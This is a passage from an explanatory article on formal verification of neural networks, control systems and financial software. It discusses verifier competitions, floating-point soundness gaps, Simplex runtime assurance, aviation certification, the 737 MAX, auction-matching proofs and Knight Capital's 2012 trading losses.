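The winner, which also won in 2025, combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound on a graphics processor. SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry, searched for counterexamples and then computed linear bounds without splitting. It proved 544 properties and the winner proved 1,982, which gives a rough idea of how much splitting and its refinements add.

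The largest network in the competition was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million weights and about 150,000 input values. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties specified for VGG-16, some of which allowed changes to only a few pixels. VGG-16 is still far smaller than current language models, which have billions of weights. Size is a poor predictor of difficulty, however. The two vision transformers in the competition had fewer than 80,000 weights each, and the winner solved only 123 of their 200 instances. It solved 38 of 60 instances on a set of image classifiers chosen partly because they were hard to verify. No tool proved any of the 45 properties specified for some traffic-sign classifiers, although the winner found counterexamples to 36 of them.

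The 94% is a share of instances that researchers selected for a competition, so it does not mean tools can verify 94% of the networks in use. Some benchmarks omit the easy cases, while others use properties that almost every tool could solve.

The wrong answers deserve more attention than the ranking. The lowest-placed tool, Agate, gave 955 wrong answers, which its developer partly blames on a late bug that produced invalid counterexamples. Anyone can catch an invalid counterexample by running the network on the proposed input, but a false proof is harder to detect. When tools disagree, the organisers ask for a valid counterexample from the tool that reports a violation, so a false proof is penalised only if another tool finds one. A tool called ACT reported proofs of all 200 vision-transformer properties, far more than the winner. Those proofs may be correct, but ACT gave ten wrong answers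 on other benchmarks, and most instances with known counterexamples had been removed from the vision-transformer benchmark, so the competition offers little evidence either way.

Some benchmarks test for false proofs directly. One encodes 3-SAT puzzles with known answers, using the construction above, and another contains networks with deliberately hidden counterexamples. The organisers eventually want to require each tool to output a proof that can be checked separately. Users would then not have to trust the code of tools such as Vibecheck, which researchers at Stony Brook University created in two months with an AI coding assistant. Vibecheck came second and gave no wrong answers, which is good test evidence of its reliability.

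### Real numbers and computer arithmetic

Most verifiers model a network as a function on real numbers. The computer that runs the network uses floating-point numbers, which are rounded to a limited number of digits. In single precision, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴, so (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ gives 0 instead of 1. Computing 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 from left to right gives the correct answer, so the result depends on the order of operations. Graphics processors often add numbers in an order that varies from run to run.

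A property proved over the real numbers can fail when the network runs in floating-point arithmetic. Suppose someone adds a small component to the network in the worked example that computes s = (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ and subtracts 2(1 − s) from the output. Over the real numbers, s is 1, so the output doesn't change and the proof that y is at least 0 remains valid. A machine that uses single precision rounds 2²⁴ + 1 to 2²⁴, so s is 0 and every output is 2 too low.

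Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks with hidden components of this kind, which detected the arithmetic precision or the order of operations and changed the network's behaviour accordingly. These components fooled every verifier they tested. More exact arithmetic in the verifier does not help, because it only makes the analysis more faithful to the ideal network, which isn't the one that runs. Separately, Reluplex itself used floating-point arithmetic, so Katz and colleagues could not guarantee that rounding never affected an answer.

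For an honestly trained network with a large margin, ordinary rounding will probably not reverse the result. The danger is greater when a buyer gets a network from a supplier who knows which hardware it will run on. A certificate should therefore name the hardware, software and numerical precision it covers. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic, whose rounding errors have known limits, as a promising alternative.

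The same gap affects the competition. Its organisers run each proposed counterexample on one fixed version of the software. If the output falls short of violating the property by no more than 0.0001, the tool that proposed the counterexample gets full points, but the result does not count against another tool that reports a proof, so both can score with opposite answers to the same question.

### Probabilities instead of a yes or no

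A property may fail only for a few inputs that rarely occur. Probabilistic verification determines how likely the network is to satisfy the property, given a probability distribution for its inputs.

In the worked network, suppose every input between 0 and 1 is equally likely and the property is that y is at least 0.5. The property holds whenever x₂ is at least 0.5, which has probability 50%. It fails whenever x₂ is below 0.25 and x₁ is at least 0.25, which has probability 18.75%. The property therefore holds with probability between 50% and 81.25%. Dividing the remaining inputs into smaller regions and checking each one would narrow this range towards the exact value, about 72%.

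*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) automates this for inputs with normally distributed noise. The program repeatedly takes the undecided region with the highest probability, uses samples to estimate the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs, and splits the region along it. It then uses linear bounds to prove some of the pieces safe or unsafe. Unlike an estimate from random tests, the resulting range is guaranteed to contain the true probability, provided the noise follows the assumed distribution.

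### Small changes to an image, and pedestrians

Many of the competition's image benchmarks check local robustness. A network is δ-locally robust at an input x if changing each value in x by at most δ never changes the label. This is an exact statement, so a verifier can check it. For one input to an ACAS Xu network, Katz and colleagues proved that the advice stayed the same for changes of up to 0.025, but found a counterexample at 0.05.

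Training a network to be provably robust reduces its accuracy. Ladner and colleagues include results for image classifiers that Kaulen trained for this purpose. One classified 83.5% of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved that it was both correct and robust on 66.0% when each colour value could change by up to 2 steps out of 255. For a similar network trained to withstand changes of up to 8 steps, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%.

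Local robustness is also a weaker guarantee than its name suggests. A network that labels every image "no pedestrian" is perfectly robust, because its label never changes, even when it is wrong. And a proof about one photograph does not cover the next, which may differ by far more than δ in most pixels.

A carmaker wants to know whether the network reports a pedestrian whenever there is one. Stating that as a property would require defining which arrays of pixel values show a pedestrian. *CAMUS* (2019) points out that every such array is technically an image, but few make sense, and nobody can describe which ones do. According to *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), formal logic needs symbols with a defined meaning, which raw pixels do not supply. The difficulty of specifying the task is also why engineers use neural networks for it. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns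 in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) describes their not needing an explicit specification as a virtue. According to *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019), research has largely fallen back on properties such as local robustness because they don't require anyone to describe a set of images.

One partial solution is to define the images by how a computer makes them. In a simulated street scene, the pedestrian's position is a setting, so engineers can state a property over the simulator's settings, for example that the network detects the pedestrian at every position within 30 metres. *CAMUS* proposes this, and *Generate and Verify* (2020) replaces the hand-built simulator with a generative model, a network trained to produce realistic images. Competition tools can already handle small cases. In one benchmark, a network draws a vehicle at a chosen distance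 and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. The two leading tools settled 20 of 21 properties, proving 8 and refuting 12. But such a proof covers only pedestrians or vehicles as the generator draws them, so validation is still needed to check whether real ones look similar enough.

Engineers can also state properties of the network's outputs over time, which doesn't require a definition of a pedestrian. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022) gives the example of the Uber test car that hit a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The car's sensors had detected the pedestrian, but its software kept changing the object's label and so could not predict the pedestrian's path. A rule that an object must keep the same label from one moment to the next would have exposed the fault in recorded data. The rule would not catch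 a system that consistently labelled the pedestrian as a bicycle.

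## Control systems: proving the loop and guarding the controller

The aircraft proofs in the last section each covered a single piece of advice, so they could not rule out a collision. A controller issues a long series of commands, and each one changes the physical system, which sensors then measure to produce the controller's next input. A proof of safety therefore has to cover the controller and the physical system together, a combination engineers call a closed loop.

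Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit the wall, so it still satisfies the safety requirement, but no command can now prevent the crash. In their terms, the constraint set contains every state that satisfies the requirement, and the safe set is the part of it from which the closed loop will continue to satisfy the requirement forever. The safe set depends on the brakes as well as the software, so the same program can be safe in one car and unsafe in another.

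A safe set is an invariant, like the 9.8 m water level in the first section. Most of the work lies in finding one.

### Reachable sets and Lyapunov functions

The most direct method is to compute an over-approximation of the loop's reachable set, which is the set of all states it can get into. Suppose a robot is between 2.9 m and 3.1 m from a wall, and a verifier has shown that at any of these distances the controller will choose an approach speed between 1.0 and 1.2 m/s and hold it for half a second. After that half second, the robot must be between 2.3 m and 2.6 m from the wall. The verifier then bounds the controller's output for these new distances, moves the interval forward again, and repeats.

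In that one step the interval grew from 0.2 m to 0.3 m wide. Over many steps it can grow until it includes collisions that could never happen. A calculation that covers 20 steps also proves nothing about step 21, unless the interval at one of those 20 steps lies entirely inside an earlier one.

A certificate makes it possible to verify a system without following it step by step. The oldest kind is the Lyapunov function, which gives each state a number that behaves like energy. The number is zero at the state where the system should settle and positive everywhere else, and it falls whenever the system moves. Since the number never rises, a system that starts in the region where it is at most c stays there.

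Hobbs and colleagues analyze a weight on a damped spring, with position x, velocity v and acceleration −x − v. Both x and v must stay between −1 and 1. Their function is V = 1.2x² + 0.2xv + 1.1v², and its rate of change is −0.2x² − 2v², which is negative unless the weight is at rest at x = 0. The region where V is at most 1 fits inside both limits, so a weight that starts in that region stays there and never exceeds either limit.

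If x and v are both 0.9, the weight is within both limits, but V is about 2, so the proof does not cover this state. The weight passes x = 1 about an eighth of a second later. The proof also leaves out a weight at rest at x = 0.95, although that state is safe. Certificates usually exclude some safe states.

### A robot and a wall

A barrier function is a certificate for safety alone. Suppose a robot must stay at least 1 m from a wall. If d is its distance from the wall, the barrier function is B = d − 1, the distance it has left. The designer chooses a rate γ and limits the approach speed v as follows:

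v ≤ γ(d − 1)

At a rate of 1 per second, the speed limit is 2 m/s at 3 m, 1 m/s at 2 m, and zero at 1 m. Even if the robot always moves as fast as the rule allows, the remaining distance B shrinks at a rate proportional to itself, so B(t) = B(0)e^(−γt). A robot that starts with 2 m left has 0.74 m left after one second and 0.27 m after two, and the remaining distance never reaches zero.

Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, state the general conditions:

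- B is at least 0 in every starting state.
- B is below 0 in every unsafe state.
- Wherever B is at least 0, its rate of change plus α(B) is at least 0, where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0.

For the robot, the rate of change of B is −v and α(B) is γB, so the last condition is the speed limit. A larger γ lets the robot approach faster and slow down later.

The argument doesn't depend on how the robot chooses its speed, so a neural network can choose it, provided that a filter corrects the network's output. If the network outputs 3 m/s at a distance of 3 m, the filter lowers this to 2 m/s, the closest speed that the rule allows.

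The argument assumes that the speed can change at any instant. If the controller sets the speed only every half second and the rate is 3 per second, the limit at 3 m is 6 m/s, and the robot reaches the wall by the next decision. To prevent this, the rate multiplied by the interval must be at most 1. The limit must also account for braking. With a rate of 1, the rule allows 4 m/s at 5 m, but a robot that can slow down by only 1 m/s each second needs 8 m to stop. For a maximum deceleration a, the right limit is √(2a(d − 1)), the form Hobbs and colleagues derive for a vehicle approaching an obstacle. With a = 1 m/s², it gives about 2.8 m/s at 5 m.

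A barrier function doesn't show that a system reaches its goal, since a robot that never moves also satisfies its barrier condition. To prove both safety and reaching the goal, engineers can combine a barrier function with a Lyapunov function. Mandal, Newell and colleagues (2024) did this in *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* for a network that steers one spacecraft to dock with another. Their problem has a speed limit similar to the robot's, 0.2 m/s plus a small amount that grows with distance. The combined certificate proved that the controller was safe, while several methods based on reachable sets failed to give useful guarantees. To make verification easier, they trained networks with layers of 20 units instead of 256 and started the spacecraft within 5 m of its target instead of 150 m.

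### A verified backup for an unverified controller

Large networks are often beyond this kind of proof, but the Simplex architecture lets engineers use them anyway. The network normally runs the system as an untrusted controller, and a switch hands control to a simpler, verified backup before the situation becomes unrecoverable. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares this to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes.

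Suppose the robot is approaching the wall at 2 m/s, its backup brakes at 1 m/s², and the switch checks every 0.1 seconds. In the worst case, the untrusted controller accelerates at 1 m/s² until the next check, which takes the robot 0.205 m closer and raises its speed to 2.1 m/s. Braking then takes another 2.205 m, so the backup must take over if a check finds the robot less than 2.41 m from the wall. If the backup took over only when the robot was 1 m away, the robot would hit the wall at 1.4 m/s even with its brakes fully on.

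For the guarantee to hold, the switch needs:

- the current state, with a bound on the sensor error (if the distance reading may be 0.1 m too high, the handover point moves to 3.51 m)
- the recoverable set, meaning the states from which the backup can keep the system safe
- a limit on how far the system can move before the backup takes effect, including any delay in the calculation or the brakes

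According to *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020), the usual method is to shrink the recoverable set by a margin that covers the largest possible change in one time step. The calculation must also finish on time. Henzinger and colleagues designed a monitor that checks a barrier function only in the region the system could soon enter. Their guarantee requires each check to finish before the next observation arrives.

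The switch needs no information about how the untrusted controller works, so developers can replace the controller without repeating the proof. This is a large advantage when the controller is a network they retrain often.

Engineers can work out the switching rule in advance or during operation. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) derives it from a barrier function and tests it on a model of a small electricity grid run by a neural controller. The backup took over only shortly before a violation became unavoidable. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* computes a car's reachable set as the car drives. The system switches to the backup if that set touches an obstacle or another vehicle's reachable set. Even the backup does not need its own proof. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance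 of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that proof with checks during operation. This method kept groups of simulated F-16s from colliding even though their neural controllers sometimes gave unsafe commands.

A weak backup limits what the whole system can do, because the untrusted controller has only as much freedom as the backup's certified region allows. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) point this out in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, and enlarge the region by letting the system choose between several backups. In the traditional design, the backup keeps control for good once it takes over. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) added a rule for returning control to the network, and retrained the network after its mistakes. One of their test cases was an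 artificial pancreas, a kind of device covered in a later section.

### The F-16's automatic pull-up

In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds. A system called Auto GCAS then rolled the wings level, pulled up, and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Hobbs and colleagues treat this as an example of Simplex, with the pilot as the untrusted controller.

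The designers ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering. The system must not act if a subsystem it relies on has failed, and the pilot can interrupt it or turn it off. Not interfering ranked so high because pilots would not accept a nuisance. One said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots switch the system off, leaving them unprotected.

To decide when a pull-up counted as a nuisance, researchers in 1995 had pilots dive towards the ground and recover when they became uncomfortable. The flights gave a threshold of 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment to recover. A proof can show that the aircraft clears the ground if the manoeuvre starts by then, but the threshold came from the pilots' judgement.

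Auto GCAS relies on a terrain map and ordinary navigation instruments. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, consider such guards much easier to trust than ones that use machine learning to detect their surroundings. A conventional navigation system can keep a drone inside a permitted block of airspace, whatever its AI does. But a guard that stops a car from hitting pedestrians has to detect them first. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, recommend Simplex for systems built on large AI models, but warn that if perception misses a pedestrian, later reasoning may be formally correct but based on false information about the surroundings.

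### Safety Nets: correcting every known error in advance

If a network has few enough possible inputs, engineers can check all of them before the system is used and correct the mistakes. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, did this at the German Aerospace Center for two collision-avoidance systems, HCAS and VCAS. HCAS advises pilots to turn, and VCAS advises them to climb or descend. Both are open-source simplifications of ACAS X, the family that includes the ACAS Xu system from the last section. The method has four steps:

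1. Take a table that gives the best advice at every point on a grid of possible encounters.
2. Train small networks to reproduce the advice.
3. Run the networks on every grid point, and store the correct answer wherever they are wrong.
4. In flight, round the measured situation to the nearest grid point. If the error table has an entry for that point, use it, and otherwise use the network.

The researchers trained and tested the networks on the same data, which is normally bad practice. Here it makes sense, because the networks only have to memorise a known table. The results were as follows (one MiB is slightly more than a million bytes):

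| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks and grid points per network | 40 × 53,792 | 9 × 4,053,465 |
| Average share the networks got right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Memory for the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Memory for the error table | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

With the corrections, both systems agree with the original tables at every grid point. Computing each answer took less than 0.1 milliseconds on a workstation, and the aircraft system needs a new one only about once a second. Both would fit on a current flight computer with 512 MB of memory.

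Christensen and colleagues compare these sizes with the 4 GiB or more that a table-based ACAS X needs, which gives reductions of about 860 times for HCAS and 18 times for VCAS. This comparison overstates the savings, because the tables they compressed are much smaller. HCAS has about 2.2 million grid points and VCAS about 36.5 million. Storing the advice at each point in one byte would take about 2 MiB and 35 MiB, less than the Safety Nets, and would require no network. A more compact error table would bring the VCAS Safety Net down to an estimated 20 MiB. Any real benefit would come with full-size systems. A comparable grid for ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion points for each network. Christensen and colleagues warn that their figures don't predict the size of a certified product.

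The guarantee of agreement also applies only at the grid points. For altitude differences above 4,000 feet, the VCAS grid has one point every 1,000 feet, so the system treats an aircraft 5,400 feet above as 5,000 feet above. The original system interpolates between the scores at neighbouring points, so the two systems can give different advice between grid points. An earlier Safety Nets study used neural-network verifiers to prove agreement throughout small boxes of inputs, but only for one pair of aircraft speeds and one moment in the encounter. HCAS, too, assumes that both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second.

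### Who checked the original table

A controller that matches a table perfectly also reproduces any flaws in the table. The ACAS X tables come from an optimisation program that weighs near-collisions against unnecessary alerts, using penalties the designers chose. The program looks for the best average score, so it does not rule out near-collisions.

In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) checked a development version of ACAS X. Proving the whole table safe was impractical, so they used a theorem prover to find conditions under which a piece of advice prevents every near-collision, defined as coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. They then tested the table's advice against these conditions at all 648 billion stored states, which took a cluster of ten computers about eight days.

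The researchers found between 32 million and 899 million states where a safe alternative existed but the table chose advice that later advice might be unable to correct. The number depended on how quickly and strongly they assumed pilots would respond, and was at most 0.14% of all states. Not all of these states are dangerous, because the conditions are stricter than necessary. But in one case from a related check, the table told one pilot to stop climbing when the two aircraft would have passed safely if they had flown straight on. Following that advice without a later correction would have led to a near-collision. The ACAS X team had found the same problem in simulations and was fixing it.

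Jeannin and colleagues call their comparison a test rather than a verification because it did not cover the space between the stored states. Their proofs also assumed that the other aircraft flew in a straight line. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer later allowed the other aircraft to manoeuvre within limits in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021). Some limit is unavoidable because no strategy can guarantee escape from a more agile aircraft.

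None of this work certifies the simplified tables in the Safety Nets study. Christensen and colleagues cite earlier proofs that networks based on HCAS and VCAS avoid collisions under certain conditions, but their own check assumes the tables are correct.

### What aviation authorities ask for

In commercial aviation, a failure that would prevent a safe landing must occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that showing this by testing alone would take about a billion hours without failure, or 115,000 years. Even with 1,000 aircraft flying constantly, it would take more than a century. Manufacturers therefore also have to show, from how they designed and built the system, that it probably has no serious faults. This evidence lets them predict more from the same amount of testing. If nothing else is known, n hours without failure give an even chance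 of n more, but with 95% confidence that the system has no faults, they support a prediction of about 10n more.

The software standard DO-178C applies stricter rules to software whose failure could do more harm, from level E up to level A. Its formal-methods supplement, DO-333, lets manufacturers replace some reviews and tests with proofs, but they must justify the method and its assumptions and still test the program on the real hardware. DO-178C also expects engineers to trace code back to requirements, which is hard with a neural network because no single weight corresponds to a requirement. According to Christensen and colleagues, developers have fitted machine learning into the existing process up to level C for a few applications, such as reading runway signs, but higher levels need new methods.

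The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has begun to describe such methods. Its 2024 concept paper on machine learning sets objectives for what it calls learning assurance, the evidence that training has produced a suitable network. Applicants should check the network against its requirements, both after training and once it is part of the system. They should also give a numerical bound on how well its performance carries over to inputs outside the training data. According to the paper, though, the bounds from statistical theory are usually too loose to be useful for large networks.

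Christensen and colleagues argue that Safety Nets meet these objectives by design, because the researchers have checked every input on the grid. This kind of check works only for inputs that can be listed, which excludes camera images. Even for collision avoidance, it doesn't show whether the advice is safe when a real encounter is rounded to the nearest grid point, so an authority would need separate evidence for that.

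The rules are still changing. When the Safety Nets study appeared in 2026, EASA was consulting on a new version of its paper that covers AI in general. SAE and EUROCAE, the American and European bodies that write many aviation standards, have a joint group working on a standard for machine learning, AS6983. The study describes the standard as forthcoming, but other researchers have already used its objectives to draw up a certification argument for an ACAS Xu Safety Net.

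### The Boeing 737 MAX

All these standards start from requirements, which may be wrong. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing had added a flight-control function called MCAS to the 737 MAX because its larger engines changed how the aircraft handled. MCAS pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. In both crashes, the sensor in use gave a false reading, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down.

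Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct an MCAS fault. Indonesia's accident investigators concluded in 2019 that Boeing's assumptions about pilots followed industry guidelines but were wrong. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions by moving the tail surface in a simulator, without simulating the sensor fault that would cause the movement. The pilots therefore did not face the confusing alarms that such a fault sets off.

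How far MCAS moved the tail surface depended on how quickly the pilot reacted. It moved the surface by about 0.27 degrees per second, up to 2.5 degrees each time. If the pilot reacted within four seconds, as official guidance assumed, the surface would move up to about 1.1 degrees, but a ten-second delay would allow the full 2.5. A US House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to react in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic. Boeing did not tell the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, about this.

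The FAA was poorly placed to find the problem itself, partly because it lets manufacturers' employees do much of the certification work on its behalf. Boeing first presented MCAS as a minor change to an existing system. At that stage MCAS could move the tail surface by only 0.6 degrees, but Boeing later raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. According to the US Department of Transportation's inspector general, FAA flight-test staff knew about the increase, but key certification engineers did not. An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to independently assess Boeing's plans for certifying it.

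Bloomfield and Rushby classify MCAS as a system failure, in which parts interact in ways nobody anticipated, sometimes after one of them breaks. Investigators blamed the design of MCAS, not errors in its code, so a proof that the code met its specification would probably have succeeded. A proof about the closed loop could have exposed the danger, but only if the environment model had included a false sensor reading and a slow pilot. The designers of Auto GCAS had considered such failures and required it not to act if a supporting subsystem failed.

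The FAA grounded the aircraft until November 2020. Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors and to act only once each time they show that the nose is too high. That December, Congress barred the FAA from delegating approval of critical new design features until the agency itself has reviewed the assumptions about how pilots will react.

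## Finance: proving order matching, trading limits and contract code

Order matching is probably the easiest part of finance to verify. The orders exist only as records in the stock exchange's own computers, so matching cannot go wrong because of a false sensor reading, which is how the 737 MAX crashes began. The exchange can store prices as whole numbers of cents, which avoids the rounding errors that complicate neural-network verification. The rules for matching buyers with sellers are already precise, and the matching program does little more than carry them out. Limits on a trading firm's orders, and programs that hold money on a blockchain, share some of these advantages.

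### The properties of a good match

Many stock exchanges open the day with a call auction. They collect orders for a fixed period and then match them all at once. A buyer's order, or bid, states a quantity and the highest acceptable price. A seller's order, or offer, states a quantity and the lowest acceptable price. Garg, Raja and colleagues (2024), in *Double Auctions*, define the main properties that a matching can have:

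- Within limits: no buyer pays more than their stated maximum, and no seller receives less than their stated minimum.
- Fair: orders follow price-time priority. Higher bids and lower offers come first, and the earlier of two equal orders comes first. No order trades unless every order ahead of it on the same side trades in full.
- Single price: every trade happens at the same price.
- Maximum volume: no other matching within the limits trades more shares.

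These properties can conflict. Suppose two buyers bid $10 and $6 for one share each, and two sellers offer one share each at $5 and $9. Two trades are possible if the $10 buyer trades with the $9 seller and the $6 buyer with the $5 seller. But a single price for both trades would have to be at least $9 to satisfy one seller and at most $6 to satisfy one buyer, so a single price allows only one trade.

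Both outcomes are fair. Two trades satisfy more people but create less total gain, which is the difference between what the buyers would pay and what the sellers would accept. That gain is $1 + $1 = $2 with two trades and $5 with one. A proof can show that a program achieves either goal, but not which goal to choose. Call auctions trade as many shares as a single price allows.

This still does not determine the price, since the one trade could happen anywhere between $5 and $10. The program that Garg and colleagues verified uses the asking price of the last seller it matches. Here that is $5, so the buyer gets the whole gain. Their theorem would also hold at $10, which would give the whole gain to the seller.

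### Checking a real exchange

Garg and colleagues wrote one program for each goal and proved both correct in Coq, a proof assistant, using about 450 lemmas and theorems. An earlier version, *Formal verification of trading in financial markets* (2019), handled only orders for a single unit, while the new programs accept any quantity.

An exchange does not have to install the verified program for it to be useful. A regulator can run it on the exchange's orders and compare the results. The two matchings may pair different buyers and sellers, but Garg and colleagues proved that any two fair matchings with the same volume give each order the same quantity. For bids, the argument is:

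1. Suppose some bid buys more in the first matching than in the second.
2. The totals are equal, so another bid must buy more in the second than in the first.
3. Take whichever of these two bids has priority. In the matching where it buys less, it is not completely filled, yet the other bid trades.
4. That matching is therefore unfair, which contradicts the assumption.

If any order's quantity differs, either the exchange broke the rules or its records are wrong. The researchers ran this check on one day's auctions for the 100 largest stocks at a prominent exchange they do not name. The checker reported violations in three. In each case, the exchange had not filled a sell order that accepted any price. The records also contained an update whose price and time, to the microsecond, matched the auction's. The researchers suspect the exchange's own system generated this update. When they removed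 the unfilled orders from the data, the violations disappeared. The exchange may have been following a rule the researchers did not know about, which only the exchange could confirm.

After the opening auction, exchanges usually match orders continuously as they arrive. In *Efficient and Verified Continuous Double Auctions*, Garg and Sarswat (2024) also verified a program for this, and it runs fast enough to help monitor existing exchanges.

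Regulators can also change what an exchange has to prove. US exchanges generally may not execute a trade at a worse price than the best one displayed on another exchange. In June 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed dropping this rule, according to Law360's *SEC Proposes Rescinding Trade-Through Rule*. If the SEC drops the rule, a proof that an exchange obeys it would still be valid, but nobody would need it.

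### A ranking that goes in a circle

A dark pool is a private trading venue that does not display its orders. In 2015 the SEC fined the bank UBS $14.4 million over its dark pool, partly because the pool had accepted orders priced in illegal fractions of a cent. QA Financial reports that Denis Ignatovich, a former trader, saw the case as evidence that the industry should describe its algorithms in mathematics instead of English.

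Ignatovich and the mathematician Grant Passmore had founded a company that sells a verifier called Imandra. In June 2015, UBS filed an English description of the pool's rules with the SEC. Ignatovich and Passmore translated its ranking of orders into a formal model and used Imandra to check whether the ranking was transitive, meaning that if A comes before B and B comes before C, then A comes before C. Without this property, a program cannot reliably sort a list of orders.

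Imandra found a counterexample in 0.042 seconds. It included a negative market price, so the researchers excluded unrealistic values of this kind and ran the search again, and the tool found another. The following bids, all at the same price, show the same flaw:

| Bid | Type | Arrived | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Firm | 10:01 | 300 |
| B | Conditional | 10:02 | 500 |
| C | Conditional | 10:00 | 100 |

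A conditional order cannot trade until the trader confirms it. In the model, the larger of two conditional orders comes first, but in any other pair the earlier order does. Suppose order C arrives first, then A, then B, and only B and C are conditional, with B the larger. Then C comes before A and A comes before B because they are earlier, but B comes before C because it is larger, so the rule cannot rank all three consistently.

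Anyone can check this circle by hand, but it may not have existed in the pool itself. The company based the model on its own reading of the filing, which gives the size rule for sending invitations to conditional traders and the time rule for firm orders. If the software kept conditional and firm orders in separate lists, it would never have had to sort all three bids together. The filing's ambiguity still supports Ignatovich's complaint about English.

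The company had a commercial interest in the result. The analysis was part of its winning entry in a competition run by UBS, and Imandra's *AI Case Study* uses the same example to promote the product. In a letter about another trading venue, IEX, Imandra proposed that venues file their rules in a formal language such as its own. The counterexample shows that such filings would reveal some flaws, but not how often those flaws affect real trades, which a regulator would want to know before making everyone adopt a new language.

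### A limit on exposure

A trading firm that sends orders automatically needs a limit, L, on how much it can commit. Let E be its exposure for the day, which is the value of everything it has bought or sold plus its outstanding orders at their stated prices. A runtime guard between the trading programs and the market accepts a new order of value v only if E + v ≤ L.

The invariant is that E never exceeds L. It holds at the start of the day, when E is zero, and every possible step preserves it:

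- A new order raises E by v, but the guard has already checked that the total stays within L.
- When an order trades, its value moves from "outstanding" to "traded", so E stays the same.
- When the firm cancels an order, E falls.

Suppose the limit is $10 million and the firm has traded $6 million, with another $3 million in outstanding orders. The guard must refuse a new order for $2 million, because the total could reach $11 million. A guard that counted only completed trades would calculate $8 million and accept the order.

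The proof assumes that every order passes through the guard and that the guard handles one order at a time. If two copies of the guard both read E as $9 million and each accepts a $1 million order, the total is $11 million. The invariant limits the size of the firm's positions but not its losses, which depend on how prices move afterwards.

### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, had no firm-wide automatic limit of this kind. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how a mistake in installing software cost the firm more than $460 million on 1 August 2012. The fault was in SMARS, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market.

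1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a SMARS function called Power Peg, but left the code on its servers.
2. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that told Power Peg when it had filled a customer's order. Nobody retested Power Peg.
3. In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the setting that had once turned Power Peg on. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.
4. On 1 August, orders with that setting activated Power Peg on the eighth server. Without a working counter, it kept sending orders to the market for customers whose orders it had already filled.

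In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned a Power Peg error, but nobody acted on them. While trying to fix the problem, Knight removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those too.

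Verifying the new code would not have prevented this, because the new code worked on every server that had it. A proof that SMARS never buys or sells more shares than the customer ordered might have prevented it, if the proof had also covered the old code. That proof would have failed in 2005, when Knight moved the counter. But the SEC points out that retesting Power Peg could also have revealed the fault, and that having a second person check the installation could have prevented the losses.

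An enforced exposure limit would have helped even if nobody had found the fault. Knight's unexplained trades went into an account with a $2 million limit, but nothing stopped new orders when the account exceeded it. Staff had to watch a screen that did not display the limits. The unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so a working limit could have stopped SMARS almost immediately. The limit would have needed to run on a separate machine that every order passed through. If it had been part of the new SMARS code, the eighth server would not have had it either.

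### What Rule 15c3-5 adds

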